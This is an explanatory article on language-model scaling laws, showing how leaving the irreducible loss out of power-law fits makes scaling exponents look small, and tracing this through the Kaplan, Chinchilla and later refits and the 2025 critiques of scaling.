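# Irreducible loss, small scaling exponents and the compute cost of larger language models

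## Loss, scaling exponents and the irreducible loss

Neural scaling laws are empirical formulas that relate a neural network's prediction error to the resources used to train it. For a large language model, those resources are the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the amount of computation. A training run at the largest scale is too expensive to repeat, so developers plan it by training a series of small models, fitting a curve to their errors and extrapolating.

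Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues fitted such curves in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and found that the error fell smoothly over many orders of magnitude but very slowly, with exponents of about 0.05 to 0.1. Taken at face value, exponents that small mean that each further gain requires an enormous increase in compute. But the fitted formulas let the error fall to zero, even though text has some unpredictability that no model can remove. Leaving that unpredictability out of the formula can make the fitted exponent too small.

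### What the loss measures

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which had 50,257 entries in the experiments of Kaplan and colleagues. Training penalizes the model by −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. The penalty is zero when q is 1, 0.69 when q is 0.5, and 4.6 when q is 0.01.

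The cross-entropy loss, L, is the average penalty over many tokens. Its unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base-2 logarithms, and one bit is 0.693 nats. Losses here are in nats per token unless another unit is given. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the number of equally likely tokens that would produce the same average uncertainty. That number is 30 for a loss of 3.40 and between six and seven for a loss of 1.87.

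### Why the best possible loss is above zero

Suppose that after a certain passage writers continue with "tea" 70% of the time and with "coffee" 30% of the time. The best forecast gives exactly those probabilities, and its average loss is 0.7 × (−ln 0.7) + 0.3 × (−ln 0.3), or 0.61 nats. A model that gives each word a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.69 nats, of which 0.61 come from the variability in what writers choose and 0.08 from the model's error. A model that gives "tea" a probability of 100% has zero loss when the next word is "tea" but infinite loss when it is "coffee", so its average loss is infinite.

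The same split holds for any source and any model. With p for the true probabilities and q for the model's,

L = −Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q).

The first term on the right is the entropy of the source, which does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra surprise from using q in place of p, and it is zero only when the two are equal. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, write the loss of a language model this way, averaged over all contexts. They also point out that calibration is not enough to bring the second term to zero. A model that ignores the context and always outputs the overall frequency of each token is perfectly calibrated, since a token it gives a probability of 5% appears 5% of the time. Its loss is still high because it doesn't use the information in the context about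 the next token.

The entropy of an artificial source can be calculated from the rules that generate it, but English has no such set of rules. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small transformers (the standard architecture for language models) to predict random walks on a network of nodes, where each step goes to any neighbouring node with equal probability. When the walk is at a node with twelve neighbours, no model, however large, can achieve an average loss below ln 12, or about 2.48 nats, on the next step.

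Claude Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), got round this with a guessing game. A subject saw a passage up to some point and guessed the next letter until the guess was right. In one passage of 102 symbols, the first guess was right 79 times. Shannon used the frequencies of success on the first, second and later guesses to derive bounds on the entropy, which were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter with 100 letters of context. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a measured language-model cross-entropy of 2.56 nats per token. At three to four characters per token, this is roughly one bit per character, inside Shannon's range. A model's loss is only an upper bound on the entropy, though, so the true value could be lower.

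### Two formulas for the loss

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and C is the training compute in floating-point operations. For each token, a model uses about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, so C is about 6ND. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By this rule, its training took about 6 × 10²³ operations. Hoffmann and colleagues include the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into vectors, in N, but Kaplan and colleagues don't.

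Let x stand for whichever resource is growing. The pure power law is

L = A/x^α,

and taking logarithms gives ln L = ln A − α ln x. On a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes this is a straight line with slope −α. Every tenfold increase in x multiplies the loss by the same factor, 10^−α, without end, so the loss tends to zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew that this could not go on for ever. They saw no sign of flattening at the upper end of their data, but wrote that performance must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

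The offset fit adds a constant:

L = E + A/x^α.

With the constant E included, the loss tends to E as x grows. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) used this form for images, video and mathematics in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. They called the constant the irreducible loss and the power-law term the reducible loss, and interpreted them as estimates of the entropy and the divergence. The reducible loss, L − E, is a straight line on log-log axes. Zhao and Ren (2026) show in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that L − E has a constant logarithmic slope if and only if the offset formula holds. The total loss follows a curve whose slope is close to −α where x is small and the reducible part dominates, and which flattens towards horizontal as L nears E.

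Hoffmann and colleagues combine parameters (N) and data (D) in one formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training on a finite sample. If a developer splits each compute budget C between N and D to minimize loss, both terms shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), so the loss again follows the single-resource form, with C as x. When α and β are both 1/3, the terms shrink as C^(−1/6). The exponent for compute is therefore smaller than the one for parameters or data even when all three describe the same models, which is easy to miss when papers quote a scaling exponent without specifying the resource.

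### How the offset hides the exponent

Anyone who draws a straight line through a plot of total loss is measuring the slope of ln L against ln x. Call its size at a given scale the local exponent. Under the offset fit,

dL/dx = −αA/x^(α+1), so x · dL/dx = −αA/x^α = −α(L − E).

Dividing by L and changing the sign gives

local exponent = α(L − E)/L = α(1 − E/L).

The apparent exponent is the true exponent times the reducible share of the loss. If half the loss is reducible, the plot shows half the true exponent. In *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) call the apparent exponent the "running exponent" and the constant the "pedestal".

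An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose E is 1.7, close to the 1.69 that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated, the reducible loss is also 1.7 at x = 1, and the true exponent is 1/3. The table's last column gives the best straight-line fit to the four losses on log-log axes.

| x | Loss L | Reducible loss L − E | Reducible share of L | Local exponent | Loss on the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
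| 1 | 3.40 | 1.70 | 50% | 0.167 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 2.49 | 0.79 | 32% | 0.106 | 2.64 |
| 100 | 2.07 | 0.37 | 18% | 0.059 | 2.17 |
| 1,000 | 1.87 | 0.17 | 9% | 0.030 | 1.78 |

The straight line has a slope of about 0.086, which is roughly a quarter of the true exponent and within the range of the early published values. It passes within about 6% of every point and accounts for about 95% of the variation in the logarithm of the loss. But it is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, which shows that the points follow a curve. This pattern would be hard to see with noisy measurements or a shorter range of x.

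The slope also depends on the range of scales fitted. A line through the first two points has a slope of 0.135 and a line through the last two has a slope of 0.043, although a single law with an exponent of 1/3 generated all four points. Two groups fitting the same family of models at different scales could therefore report exponents that differ by a factor of about three, even though each described its own plot correctly.

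The pure power law underestimates the exponent, which makes improvement look too slow, but it also predicts too low a loss when extrapolated beyond the data. The straight line falls below 1.7 at x of about 1,700, just past the last data point, and at x = 1,000,000 it predicts a loss of 0.98, when the true value is 1.72. A refit that raises the exponent also removes the prediction that the loss will approach zero.

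### The entropy of text and the E of a fit

In the example E was known exactly, but with real models it has to be estimated. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) notes that if the irreducible error were known, the problem would become a linear regression, since one could subtract E from the losses, take logarithms and fit a line. A slightly wrong E changes the result considerably. With the invented losses, subtracting 1.6 gives an exponent of 0.28, and subtracting 1.8 gives 0.45, so an error of 0.1 nats in E changes the exponent by between a sixth and a third of its value. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) demonstrates that on noisy data, fits of almost equal quality can diverge widely when extended to larger scales.

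E is also difficult to interpret. Hoffmann and colleagues say that it "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". This is reasonable, but it assumes, as Henighan and colleagues spell out, that an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data could match the distribution of the data exactly. If a family of models has a limitation that increasing x does not remove, the fit includes the resulting loss in E. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers that read only 50 to 100 tokens at a time, and their fits gave an E of 3.18 in one set of experiments and 2.80 in another, while their refit of the Chinchilla data gave 1.82. A value of 3.18 is not a plausible estimate of the entropy of English, though the texts and tokenizers also differ, so the gap is not a clean measure of the effect of architecture.

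Context length is probably the easiest of these limits to understand. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) defines a separate loss for predictions from n preceding tokens. Its minimum is the entropy of the next token given those n tokens, which falls as n grows. The usual training loss averages over all positions in the context, including the early ones where the model has almost no preceding text to use. A model with a 1,024-token context, the standard length for Kaplan and colleagues, therefore has its own minimum loss, which a longer context would lower even if the language stayed the same. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that on web text, the best achievable loss falls with context length roughly as a constant plus a power of that length, the same form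 as the offset fit.

It is unsettled whether that decline ends at a positive value. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how the loss of four open models depends on context length. On general web text, the loss kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, with no visible plateau, though on poetry it seemed to level off. These curves are compatible with an old conjecture that the entropy per character of long texts tends to zero, but they cannot prove it because they are upper bounds from particular models. They do weaken the idea that English has a single fixed entropy that could be measured. Barkeshli and colleagues go further and argue that the entropy of natural language has no intrinsic definition, because there is no true generative model of language from which to compute it.

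Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, because tokenizers differ in how much text a token covers. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) shows that changing the vocabulary size alone changes the entropy per token. An E of 1.7 with one tokenizer and an E of 1.9 with another may therefore describe equally predictable text. Reporting loss per byte removes this problem. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report a central E of 0.317 nats per byte for recent web text, with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334. The central value is about 0.46 bits per byte, which is below the lower bound from Shannon's game, where players had only 100 letters of context.

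E therefore depends on the text collection, tokenizer, context length and family of models together. In *First principles on AI scaling*, the blogger dynomight similarly treats the Chinchilla value of 1.69 as the formula's limit for current models only, and the minimum loss for language itself as unknown. This dependence is less of a problem for the exponent, because the local-exponent identity requires only that the loss approach a constant as x grows, whatever determines that constant.

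### Two questions about the small exponents

The identity proves that the small published exponents could be an artefact of leaving out E. But a source with E near zero and a true exponent of 0.086 would also give a shallow line, and that line would be truly straight, so only the curvature of real data can separate the two cases. There were early signs that the choice of formula matters. In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022), some estimators gave small exponents for a set of language models, while others gave about 1/3 for the same learning curves.

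Correcting the exponent doesn't change the measured losses or the amount of x needed to reach them. In the invented example, going from 2.07 to 1.87 takes ten times as much x, whether the data are described with an exponent of 0.086 or 1/3. The two exponents describe reductions in different quantities. Zhao and Ren calculate that halving the reducible loss requires multiplying x by 2^(1/α), which is 8 for an exponent of 1/3. On the straight line, halving the total loss takes about 3,200 times as much x. But halving the total loss from 3.40 means reaching 1.70, which is impossible with any finite amount of x under the offset formula. Succi and colleagues accept that the offset has a large effect on the measured exponent and still conclude that scaling is unsustainable. Whether they are right depends on how much the remaining reducible loss is worth, which can't be determined from a loss curve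 alone.

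## 2020 to 2024: from pure power laws to fits with an irreducible loss

Researchers knew before 2020 that error curves flatten at a positive value. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) divides a learning curve into three regions. In the first, the model has too few examples to learn much. In the second, the error follows a power law, and in the third, the "irreducible error region", more data no longer helps. None of the real applications in that study had reached the third region, and only toy problems confirmed that it existed. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) gave a formula with one power-law term for model size, one for data, and a constant for the irreducible error. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues cited this formula as similar to their own, but theirs had no constant. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the 2019 form, including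 the constant, to large language models in 2022.

### The pure power laws of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They varied one resource at a time. For parameters, they trained each model almost to convergence on the whole collection. For data, they trained one large model on subsets of different sizes and stopped when the test loss ceased to fall. For compute, they looked for the model size that gave the lowest loss at each budget. The three fits were

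L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³/N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³/D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸/C)^0.050,

with C in petaflop-days, a unit equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. On these laws, ten times as many parameters cut the total loss by 16%, ten times as much data by 20%, and ten times as much compute by 11%.

Kaplan and colleagues reported two values for the compute exponent. A fit to the raw results gave 0.057, but those runs all used the same batch size (the amount of text a model processes between adjustments), which wasted some compute. They then estimated how much compute each run would have needed with a small enough batch, which gave 0.050. They recommended 0.050 for predictions, but later comparisons with other studies often use 0.057.

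"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) left out the constant for irreducible loss, and its model of the best batch size shows why. That batch size should grow without limit as the loss nears its minimum, so the model needed an assumption about the minimum. The paper describes the minimum as unknown, necessarily above zero, and apparently much smaller than any loss reached in its experiments. It therefore uses a formula that treats the minimum as zero.

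Elsewhere in the same paper they derived a much higher figure. Their recipe for efficient training puts most of a larger compute budget into model size, so the number of tokens grows only as about C^0.26. The data law limits how low the loss can go with a given number of tokens, and under this recipe that limit falls only as C^−0.03. The loss predicted by the compute law falls faster, as C^−0.050, so at some budget it drops below the limit, which is impossible. They put the crossing at about 10,000 petaflop-days, 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and 1.7 nats per token, and warned that the numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The trend had to break down by then, and they conjectured that 1.7 might be a rough estimate of the entropy of text per token. Their parameter law gives a loss of 2.3 for their largest model, so a minimum of 1.7 would have been about three-quarters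 of the loss they had already reached, which is hard to reconcile with "much smaller".

Kaplan and colleagues also described the correction that later papers adopted. If someone appended a random string to every passage, the loss would rise by a constant that no model could remove. They pointed out that the distance from this noise floor (the reducible loss) would then be a more meaningful measure than the loss itself, and that even a small decrease in it might be a significant gain in quality.

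The crossing seemed to them many orders of magnitude away, but the field got close to it quickly, at least in compute. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 300 billion tokens and took about 3,600 petaflop-days by the 6ND rule. Chinchilla, two years later, took about 6,800. The GPT-3 paper extended the compute trend by two orders of magnitude and found "only a slight (if any) departure" from the power law. This was evidence for the pure form at the time, and it still doesn't fit easily with some of the later corrections.

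### Offsets for images, video and mathematics

Henighan and colleagues fitted the offset form to almost everything they studied except language. For images of 8 × 8 pixels, their fit to model size is L = 3.12 + (N/80)^−0.24, in nats per token. At a billion parameters the second term is only 0.02, or about 4 nats over the 192 tokens of an image, compared with a floor of about 600. The curve is almost flat by then, so the floor is easy to estimate. Their separate fits to data size and to compute agree closely, putting it at 599 and 602 nats per image.

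For language, they fitted pure power laws to the GPT-3 results, which showed no such flattening. They wrote that even the largest language models did not yet allow a meaningful estimate of the entropy of natural language. They also cautioned that the largest of these models had not been trained to convergence, so a deviation from the trend at the largest sizes might not be meaningful.

| Data | E, fit to model size | Exponent for N | E, fit to compute | Exponent for C |
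|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language (GPT-3 results) | none | 0.070 | none | 0.048 |
| Image captions, predicted from the image | none | 0.039 | not fitted separately | not fitted separately |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.12 | 0.24 | 3.13 | 0.19 |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 2.64 | 0.22 | 2.64 | 0.16 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.20 | 0.13 | 2.21 | 0.10 |
| Video, compressed | 1.01 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
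| Mathematics, harder than in training | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The two rows for natural language have small exponents and no offset, while every other row has an offset and an exponent of at least 0.10. The language exponents describe the total loss and the others describe the reducible loss, so the table can't show whether language is unusually hard to learn from or its exponents are small because of the formula used.

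The fitted E is not always an estimate of entropy, as the mathematics row shows. The answer to a mathematics problem follows from the question, so the entropy of the answers is zero, as Henighan and colleagues note, but the fits still gave offsets of 0.28 and 0.14. These test problems were harder than any in the training data, and the constant presumably measures what the models fail to carry over to harder problems.

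They also tested whether models still improve in useful ways as their loss nears the floor. They fine-tuned the models trained to generate 32 × 32 images to classify photographs. The generative loss had begun to flatten above about 10 million parameters, but the classification error kept falling with model size as a pure power law. They concluded that "a great deal of important semantic information" could lie in the last few bits above the floor. This evidence covers only images and one downstream task, but it is an early reason not to treat a flattening loss curve as proof that progress has stalled.

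### Chinchilla's formula and constants

The first prominent bend in a language-model scaling curve appeared in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on its 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. The paper plots loss against model size for several collections of text. From 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, the points lie close to a straight line on log-log axes, but Gopher is noticeably off the line on many of the collections. The exceptions include a collection of books. It is unclear from the paper whether Gopher had seen too little text for its size or the trend no longer follows a power law at that scale.

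Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, found strong support for the first. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to find the best split of a budget between parameters and tokens. One method took the lowest loss at each level of compute from a large set of training curves. Another compared models of different sizes at nine fixed budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations. Neither needs a formula for the loss. The third fitted L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to the final losses of all the runs, and gave

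L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

With these constants, Gopher's limited training data added about 0.25 nats to its loss, and its limited size added only 0.05. All three methods implied that a smaller model trained on more text would do better than Gopher with the same compute. Chinchilla confirmed this with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its training tokens. Its loss on a large sample of ordinary web pages was 0.667 bits per byte, 3.5% lower than Gopher's 0.691. Its average accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, was more than seven percentage points higher.

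The exponent for parameters rose from 0.076 in 2020 to 0.34, and the one for data rose from 0.095 to 0.28. Most readers, though, came to the paper for its advice on model size. The paper attributes its disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues mainly to the learning-rate schedule, which makes adjustments smaller as training proceeds, and does not present the larger exponents as a correction of their work.

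Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula using the Huber loss, a penalty that grows in proportion to a large error rather than with its square, so badly fitting runs have little influence. The runs with little compute lay furthest from the formula, and the fit in effect treated them as outliers. A setting that gave them more influence predicted the larger runs poorly. The fitted constants, including the exponents, therefore describe the upper part of the compute range better than the lower part.

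In an appendix, Hoffmann and colleagues plotted the lowest loss at each level of compute on log-log axes and fitted separate straight lines to the first, middle and last third of the points. The slopes differed, so the points lie on a curve. Adding an irreducible loss to a power law produces this kind of curvature. Hoffmann and colleagues noted instead that the curvature might mean even smaller models are optimal at large budgets, and left the question to future work.

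### The 2024 refit

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI tried to reproduce the third method (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024). They did not have the original measurements, so they reconstructed them from a published figure. Each point's position gave the model size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01 nats. This gave them data for 245 runs. They dropped five that had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and unusually high losses, and fitted the same formula to the remaining 240.

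The refitted constants differed from those in the Chinchilla paper for two reasons. First, the published exponents were rounded too heavily. The original fit had β = 0.2849, and writing it as 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens. Second, the original code averaged the penalty over the runs instead of summing it, which made the values so small that the optimizer stopped before it reached the best fit. One of Chinchilla's lead authors confirmed this.

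The same fault made some error bars far too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that the best model size grows as C^a, with the exponent a between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would take about 600,000 training runs. The original constants also implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although the other two methods gave about 20 and Chinchilla itself was trained on about 20. The refit also gives about 20, which is good independent evidence that it is the better fit.

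| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues, 240 runs | Besiroglu and colleagues, 245 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 (± 0.03) | 1.89 (± 0.04) |
| A | 406 | 482 (± 125) | 463 (± 145) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (± 0.02) | 0.345 (± 0.02) |
| B | 411 | 2,085 (± 1,293) | 12,530 (± 61,650) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (± 0.02) | 0.452 (± 0.05) |
| αβ/(α+β) | 0.155 | 0.178 | 0.196 |

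The figures in brackets are standard errors. The exponent for parameters hardly changes across the three columns, but E and β change a good deal, and in the same direction. A higher E leaves less reducible loss for the power-law terms to describe, so the data term has to fall more steeply. Adding back five runs out of 245 raises E by 0.07 nats, more than twice its standard error in the main fit. Besiroglu and colleagues had a reason to exclude those runs, but the shift suggests that the standard error understates how uncertain E is.

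### The exponent for compute

The last row of the table gives the exponent that matters most for cost, and it follows from α and β alone. With a budget C and the rule C = 6ND, choosing N also fixes D = C/(6N), so the loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β.

At the best N, the derivative with respect to N is zero. E is a constant, so it drops out, and what remains is

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

The two reducible terms therefore keep a fixed ratio to each other at every budget. Solving for N and D gives

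N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)).

Raising N to the power −α, or D to the power −β, gives the same result, C^(−αβ/(α+β)). So

L − E = K/C^γ, with γ = αβ/(α+β),

where K collects the constants. The original Chinchilla fit gives γ = 0.3392 × 0.2849/0.6241 = 0.155. The refit gives 0.3478 × 0.3658/0.7136 = 0.178.

Equivalently, 1/γ = 1/α + 1/β, so γ is about half the size of α or β when the two are roughly equal. The exponent is smaller because parameters and data have to grow together, not because of any inefficiency. Multiplying each by ten multiplies the training compute by a hundred.

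The derivation also shows that the best split between parameters and data does not depend on E, except through E's influence on the fitted α and β. This is why the Chinchilla paper could change how companies trained models without anyone worrying about E. However, E does affect estimates of how much loss can still be removed. For a model of Chinchilla's size and training data, the original constants give a loss of 1.92 nats, of which 0.23 is reducible. The refit gives a loss of 1.97, of which 0.16 is reducible, almost a third less.

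With γ = 0.178, ten times as much compute removes 34% of the reducible loss. Under Kaplan and colleagues' law, the same increase removes 11% of the total loss. Comparing the two laws properly requires starting from one and working out what the other method of measurement would have given.

### Recovering the 2020 exponent from the Chinchilla law

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) assumed that the Chinchilla law was correct, generated the losses it implies for models like those of Kaplan and colleagues, and analysed these synthetic losses as Kaplan and colleagues had analysed their real ones.

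They first needed to convert between the Chinchilla count of parameters, which includes the embeddings, and the 2020 count, which doesn't. The number of embedding parameters is proportional to the width of the network. The rest grows roughly as the cube of the width, if wider networks are also proportionally deeper, so the embeddings grow as the cube root of the rest. A fit to the sizes of the Chinchilla models gave

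total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3),

where N here counts only the non-embedding parameters. The embeddings make up half of a model when N is about 10 million. In a model with a billion non-embedding parameters they are under 5%, but in one with 790 they are more than 99%.

Pearce and Song substituted this expression into the Chinchilla loss formula and excluded the embeddings from compute as well. They then derived the best model size for each compute budget and the loss it reaches. This loss no longer follows a power law in compute, even after subtracting E, because the embeddings' share of the parameters changes with scale.

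Last, they simulated training curves for 20 models with between 790 parameters and 1.58 billion, excluding embeddings, matching the range of the 2020 study. They took the lowest loss at each compute budget and fitted a pure power law. The exponent was 0.066 with the original Chinchilla constants and 0.069 with the refit. Kaplan and colleagues had measured 0.057. Fitting a pure power law can therefore give a compute exponent less than half the true value, which was 0.155 or 0.178 in these simulations.

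This result comes from a combination of the missing offset, the exclusion of embeddings and the small size of the models. Pearce and Song name all three but do not say how much each contributes. Their equations allow a rough estimate. With the refit constants, a straight line between the smallest and largest model has a slope of 0.067, close to their fitted 0.069. Subtracting E from the losses first gives a slope of 0.128. Excluding embeddings at these model sizes therefore lowers the exponent from 0.178 to about 0.128, and leaving out the offset lowers it further, to about 0.067. The missing offset is the larger cause, at least when the steps are taken in this order.

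The small size of the models makes the embeddings important, which lowers the exponent. But the loss of small models is also far above the irreducible loss, so omitting that term distorts the slope less than it would at larger scales. The next table extends the simulated curve beyond the range of the 2020 study, again using the refit constants. The last column gives the slope of the total loss against compute on log-log axes, measured from the row above.

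| Non-embedding parameters | Total parameters | Compute without embeddings (operations) | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 790 | 440,000 | 1.4 × 10¹² | 8.74 | |
| 30,000 | 1.5 million | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 6.37 | 0.067 |
| 1 million | 5.7 million | 9.0 × 10¹⁵ | 4.88 | 0.065 |
| 30 million | 45 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ | 3.65 | 0.076 |
| 1.58 billion | 1.64 billion | 3.7 × 10²⁰ | 2.40 | 0.062 |
| 100 billion | 100 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.96 | 0.025 |

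The slope barely changes over more than eight orders of magnitude of compute, up to the size of the largest model in the 2020 study. As models grow, the offset makes the curve flatter and the shrinking share of the embeddings makes it steeper, and over this range the two effects nearly cancel. A curve with an offset of 1.82 therefore looks like a straight line when the horizontal axis leaves out the embeddings, which would explain why Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of a bend. Pearce and Song also found that a pure power law fits their synthetic data well on that axis, and they speculate that this is why Kaplan and colleagues chose that form.

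Past that point the cancellation ends and the slope drops to 0.025. Over the last two orders of magnitude of compute before GPT-3's budget, the refit constants imply that the loss should fall by about 10%, while a pure power law with an exponent of 0.048 implies 20%. The GPT-3 paper reports hardly any departure from the power law. This doesn't refute the Chinchilla constants, because GPT-3 used different text and a different tokenizer, so its E could be lower than Chinchilla's. But even if the constants explain the 2020 exponent well, they don't obviously explain the GPT-3 results that came straight after it.

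There are other reasons for caution. The recovered exponents are still 16% to 21% above 0.057, and further above the adjusted figure of 0.050. Pearce and Song list differences they did not model, including the text, the tokenizer, how word positions are handled, and the optimization. The smallest simulated model has 440,000 parameters in total, more than a hundred times fewer than the smallest in the Chinchilla study, so the lower end of the synthetic curve extrapolates a formula far below the range of its data. Pearce and Song also trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. Counting only non-embedding parameters instead of all parameters changed the exponent for the best model size from 0.49 to 0.74, close to the 0.50 and 0.73 of the two original studies. These experiments support the part of the argument about counting parameters, but they do not test the offset.

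### How training choices change the curve

In larger experiments, how parameters are counted explains less of the gap between the Kaplan and Chinchilla exponents. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, analysed more than 900 training runs of models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They started with a setup close to that of Kaplan and colleagues, in which the best model size grew as C^0.84 on one of their two text collections, and then changed one thing at a time. Including the compute of the final layer, which turns the network's output into token probabilities, lowered the exponent to 0.71. Shortening the warm-up, the initial phase in which the learning rate rises, lowered it to 0.60, because the original warm-up lasted longer than the best training length for small models. Matching the learning-rate schedule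 to the length of each run, which Hoffmann and colleagues had thought essential, made little difference. Tuning the batch size and other settings for each model size brought the exponent to 0.50, the Chinchilla value.

These exponents describe the best model size, but the same changes also affected the loss. A shorter warm-up and better tuning lowered the loss a lot for small models and only slightly for large ones, which flattens the curve of loss against compute. Badly tuned small models therefore make the loss exponent look too large, while a missing offset makes it look too small. The published 0.057 may contain both errors, so a close match between it and a simulation could be partly coincidence. After tuning, Porian and colleagues still saw some curvature in the loss and found it "fairly consistent with a saturating power law", which is a power law plus a constant.

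Together, the 2024 papers make it very likely that the 2020 compute exponent was too low for the reducible loss. They don't establish the right value, because the estimate varies from 0.155 to 0.196 depending on how a single set of runs is fitted. Pearce and Song recommended that future studies count all parameters and include an offset when relating loss to compute.

Practice was still mixed in early 2026. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares several kinds of language model and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the best loss against the logarithm of compute, with no offset. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, compares training algorithms on models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. It fits a constant plus two power-law terms, and requires the constant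 to be the same for every algorithm. The exponents from the two papers are not comparable, even though both relate loss to compute.

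## 2025: small exponents read as a limit on scaling

Two critiques of scaling in 2025 used the exponents of Kaplan and colleagues to gauge the resources that further progress would require, and neither included an offset. *The wall confronting large language models* (Coveney and Succi, 2025) concluded that raising language models to the reliability that science needs is "intractable by any reasonable measure". Six months earlier, the philosopher Toby Ord had reached the milder conclusion that scaling works but is extremely inefficient. Both arguments rest on the same short calculation, in which a small exponent means that a modest improvement requires an enormous increase in resources.

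### Language models measured against numerical simulation

Coveney and Succi work on computer simulation, where people routinely ask how fast an error shrinks as they use more computing power. A typical simulation replaces a continuous quantity, such as the temperature along a metal rod, with its values at a finite number of grid points. To estimate the slope at one point, the program takes the values a small step h to either side and divides their difference by 2h. The error is proportional to h², so halving h cuts it to a quarter. The power of h is called the order of the method, p, and here p = 2.

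Halving the grid spacing doubles the number of points on a rod but multiplies it by 2^d in d dimensions, so with G points in total, the error of a method of order p falls only as G^(−p/d). Simulations that run through time also need more time steps on a finer grid, which lowers the exponent for total computation to p/(d+1) for waves and p/(d+2) for diffusion. Monte Carlo methods average over random samples instead, and their error falls as one over the square root of the number of samples in any number of dimensions. In more than four dimensions, this is faster than the error falls on a second-order grid.

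Coveney and Succi put language models on the same scale by treating the loss as the error and the number of parameters, tokens or operations as the number of grid points. The 2020 exponents lie between 0.050 and 0.095, which Coveney and Succi round up to 0.1 as a generous estimate. If the error falls with resources x as x^(−α), halving it takes 2^(1/α) times the resources, and cutting it to a tenth takes 10^(1/α) times.

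| Method | Exponent | Resources to halve the error | Resources to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order grid, one dimension | 2 | × 1.4 | × 3.2 |
| Second-order grid, three dimensions | 0.67 | × 2.8 | × 32 |
| Monte Carlo | 0.5 | × 4 | × 100 |
| Second-order grid, twenty dimensions | 0.1 | × 1,024 | × 10¹⁰ |
| Language model, rounded exponent | 0.1 | × 1,024 | × 10¹⁰ |
| Language model, 2020 exponent for compute | 0.05 | × 1,048,576 | × 10²⁰ |

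Coveney and Succi's own examples reduce the error by a factor of ten. They write that scientists already find the hundredfold increase in resources this takes in a Monte Carlo calculation hard to accept, and that a language model would need ten billion times the resources, or 10²⁰ times the computation. A year later, Succi and colleagues summed up the argument with the example of halving the error, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the resources. In the 2025 paper, Coveney and Succi also express the same ratio in terms of time. If the amount of data doubled every year, they write, the information that models gain from it would double only every ten years.

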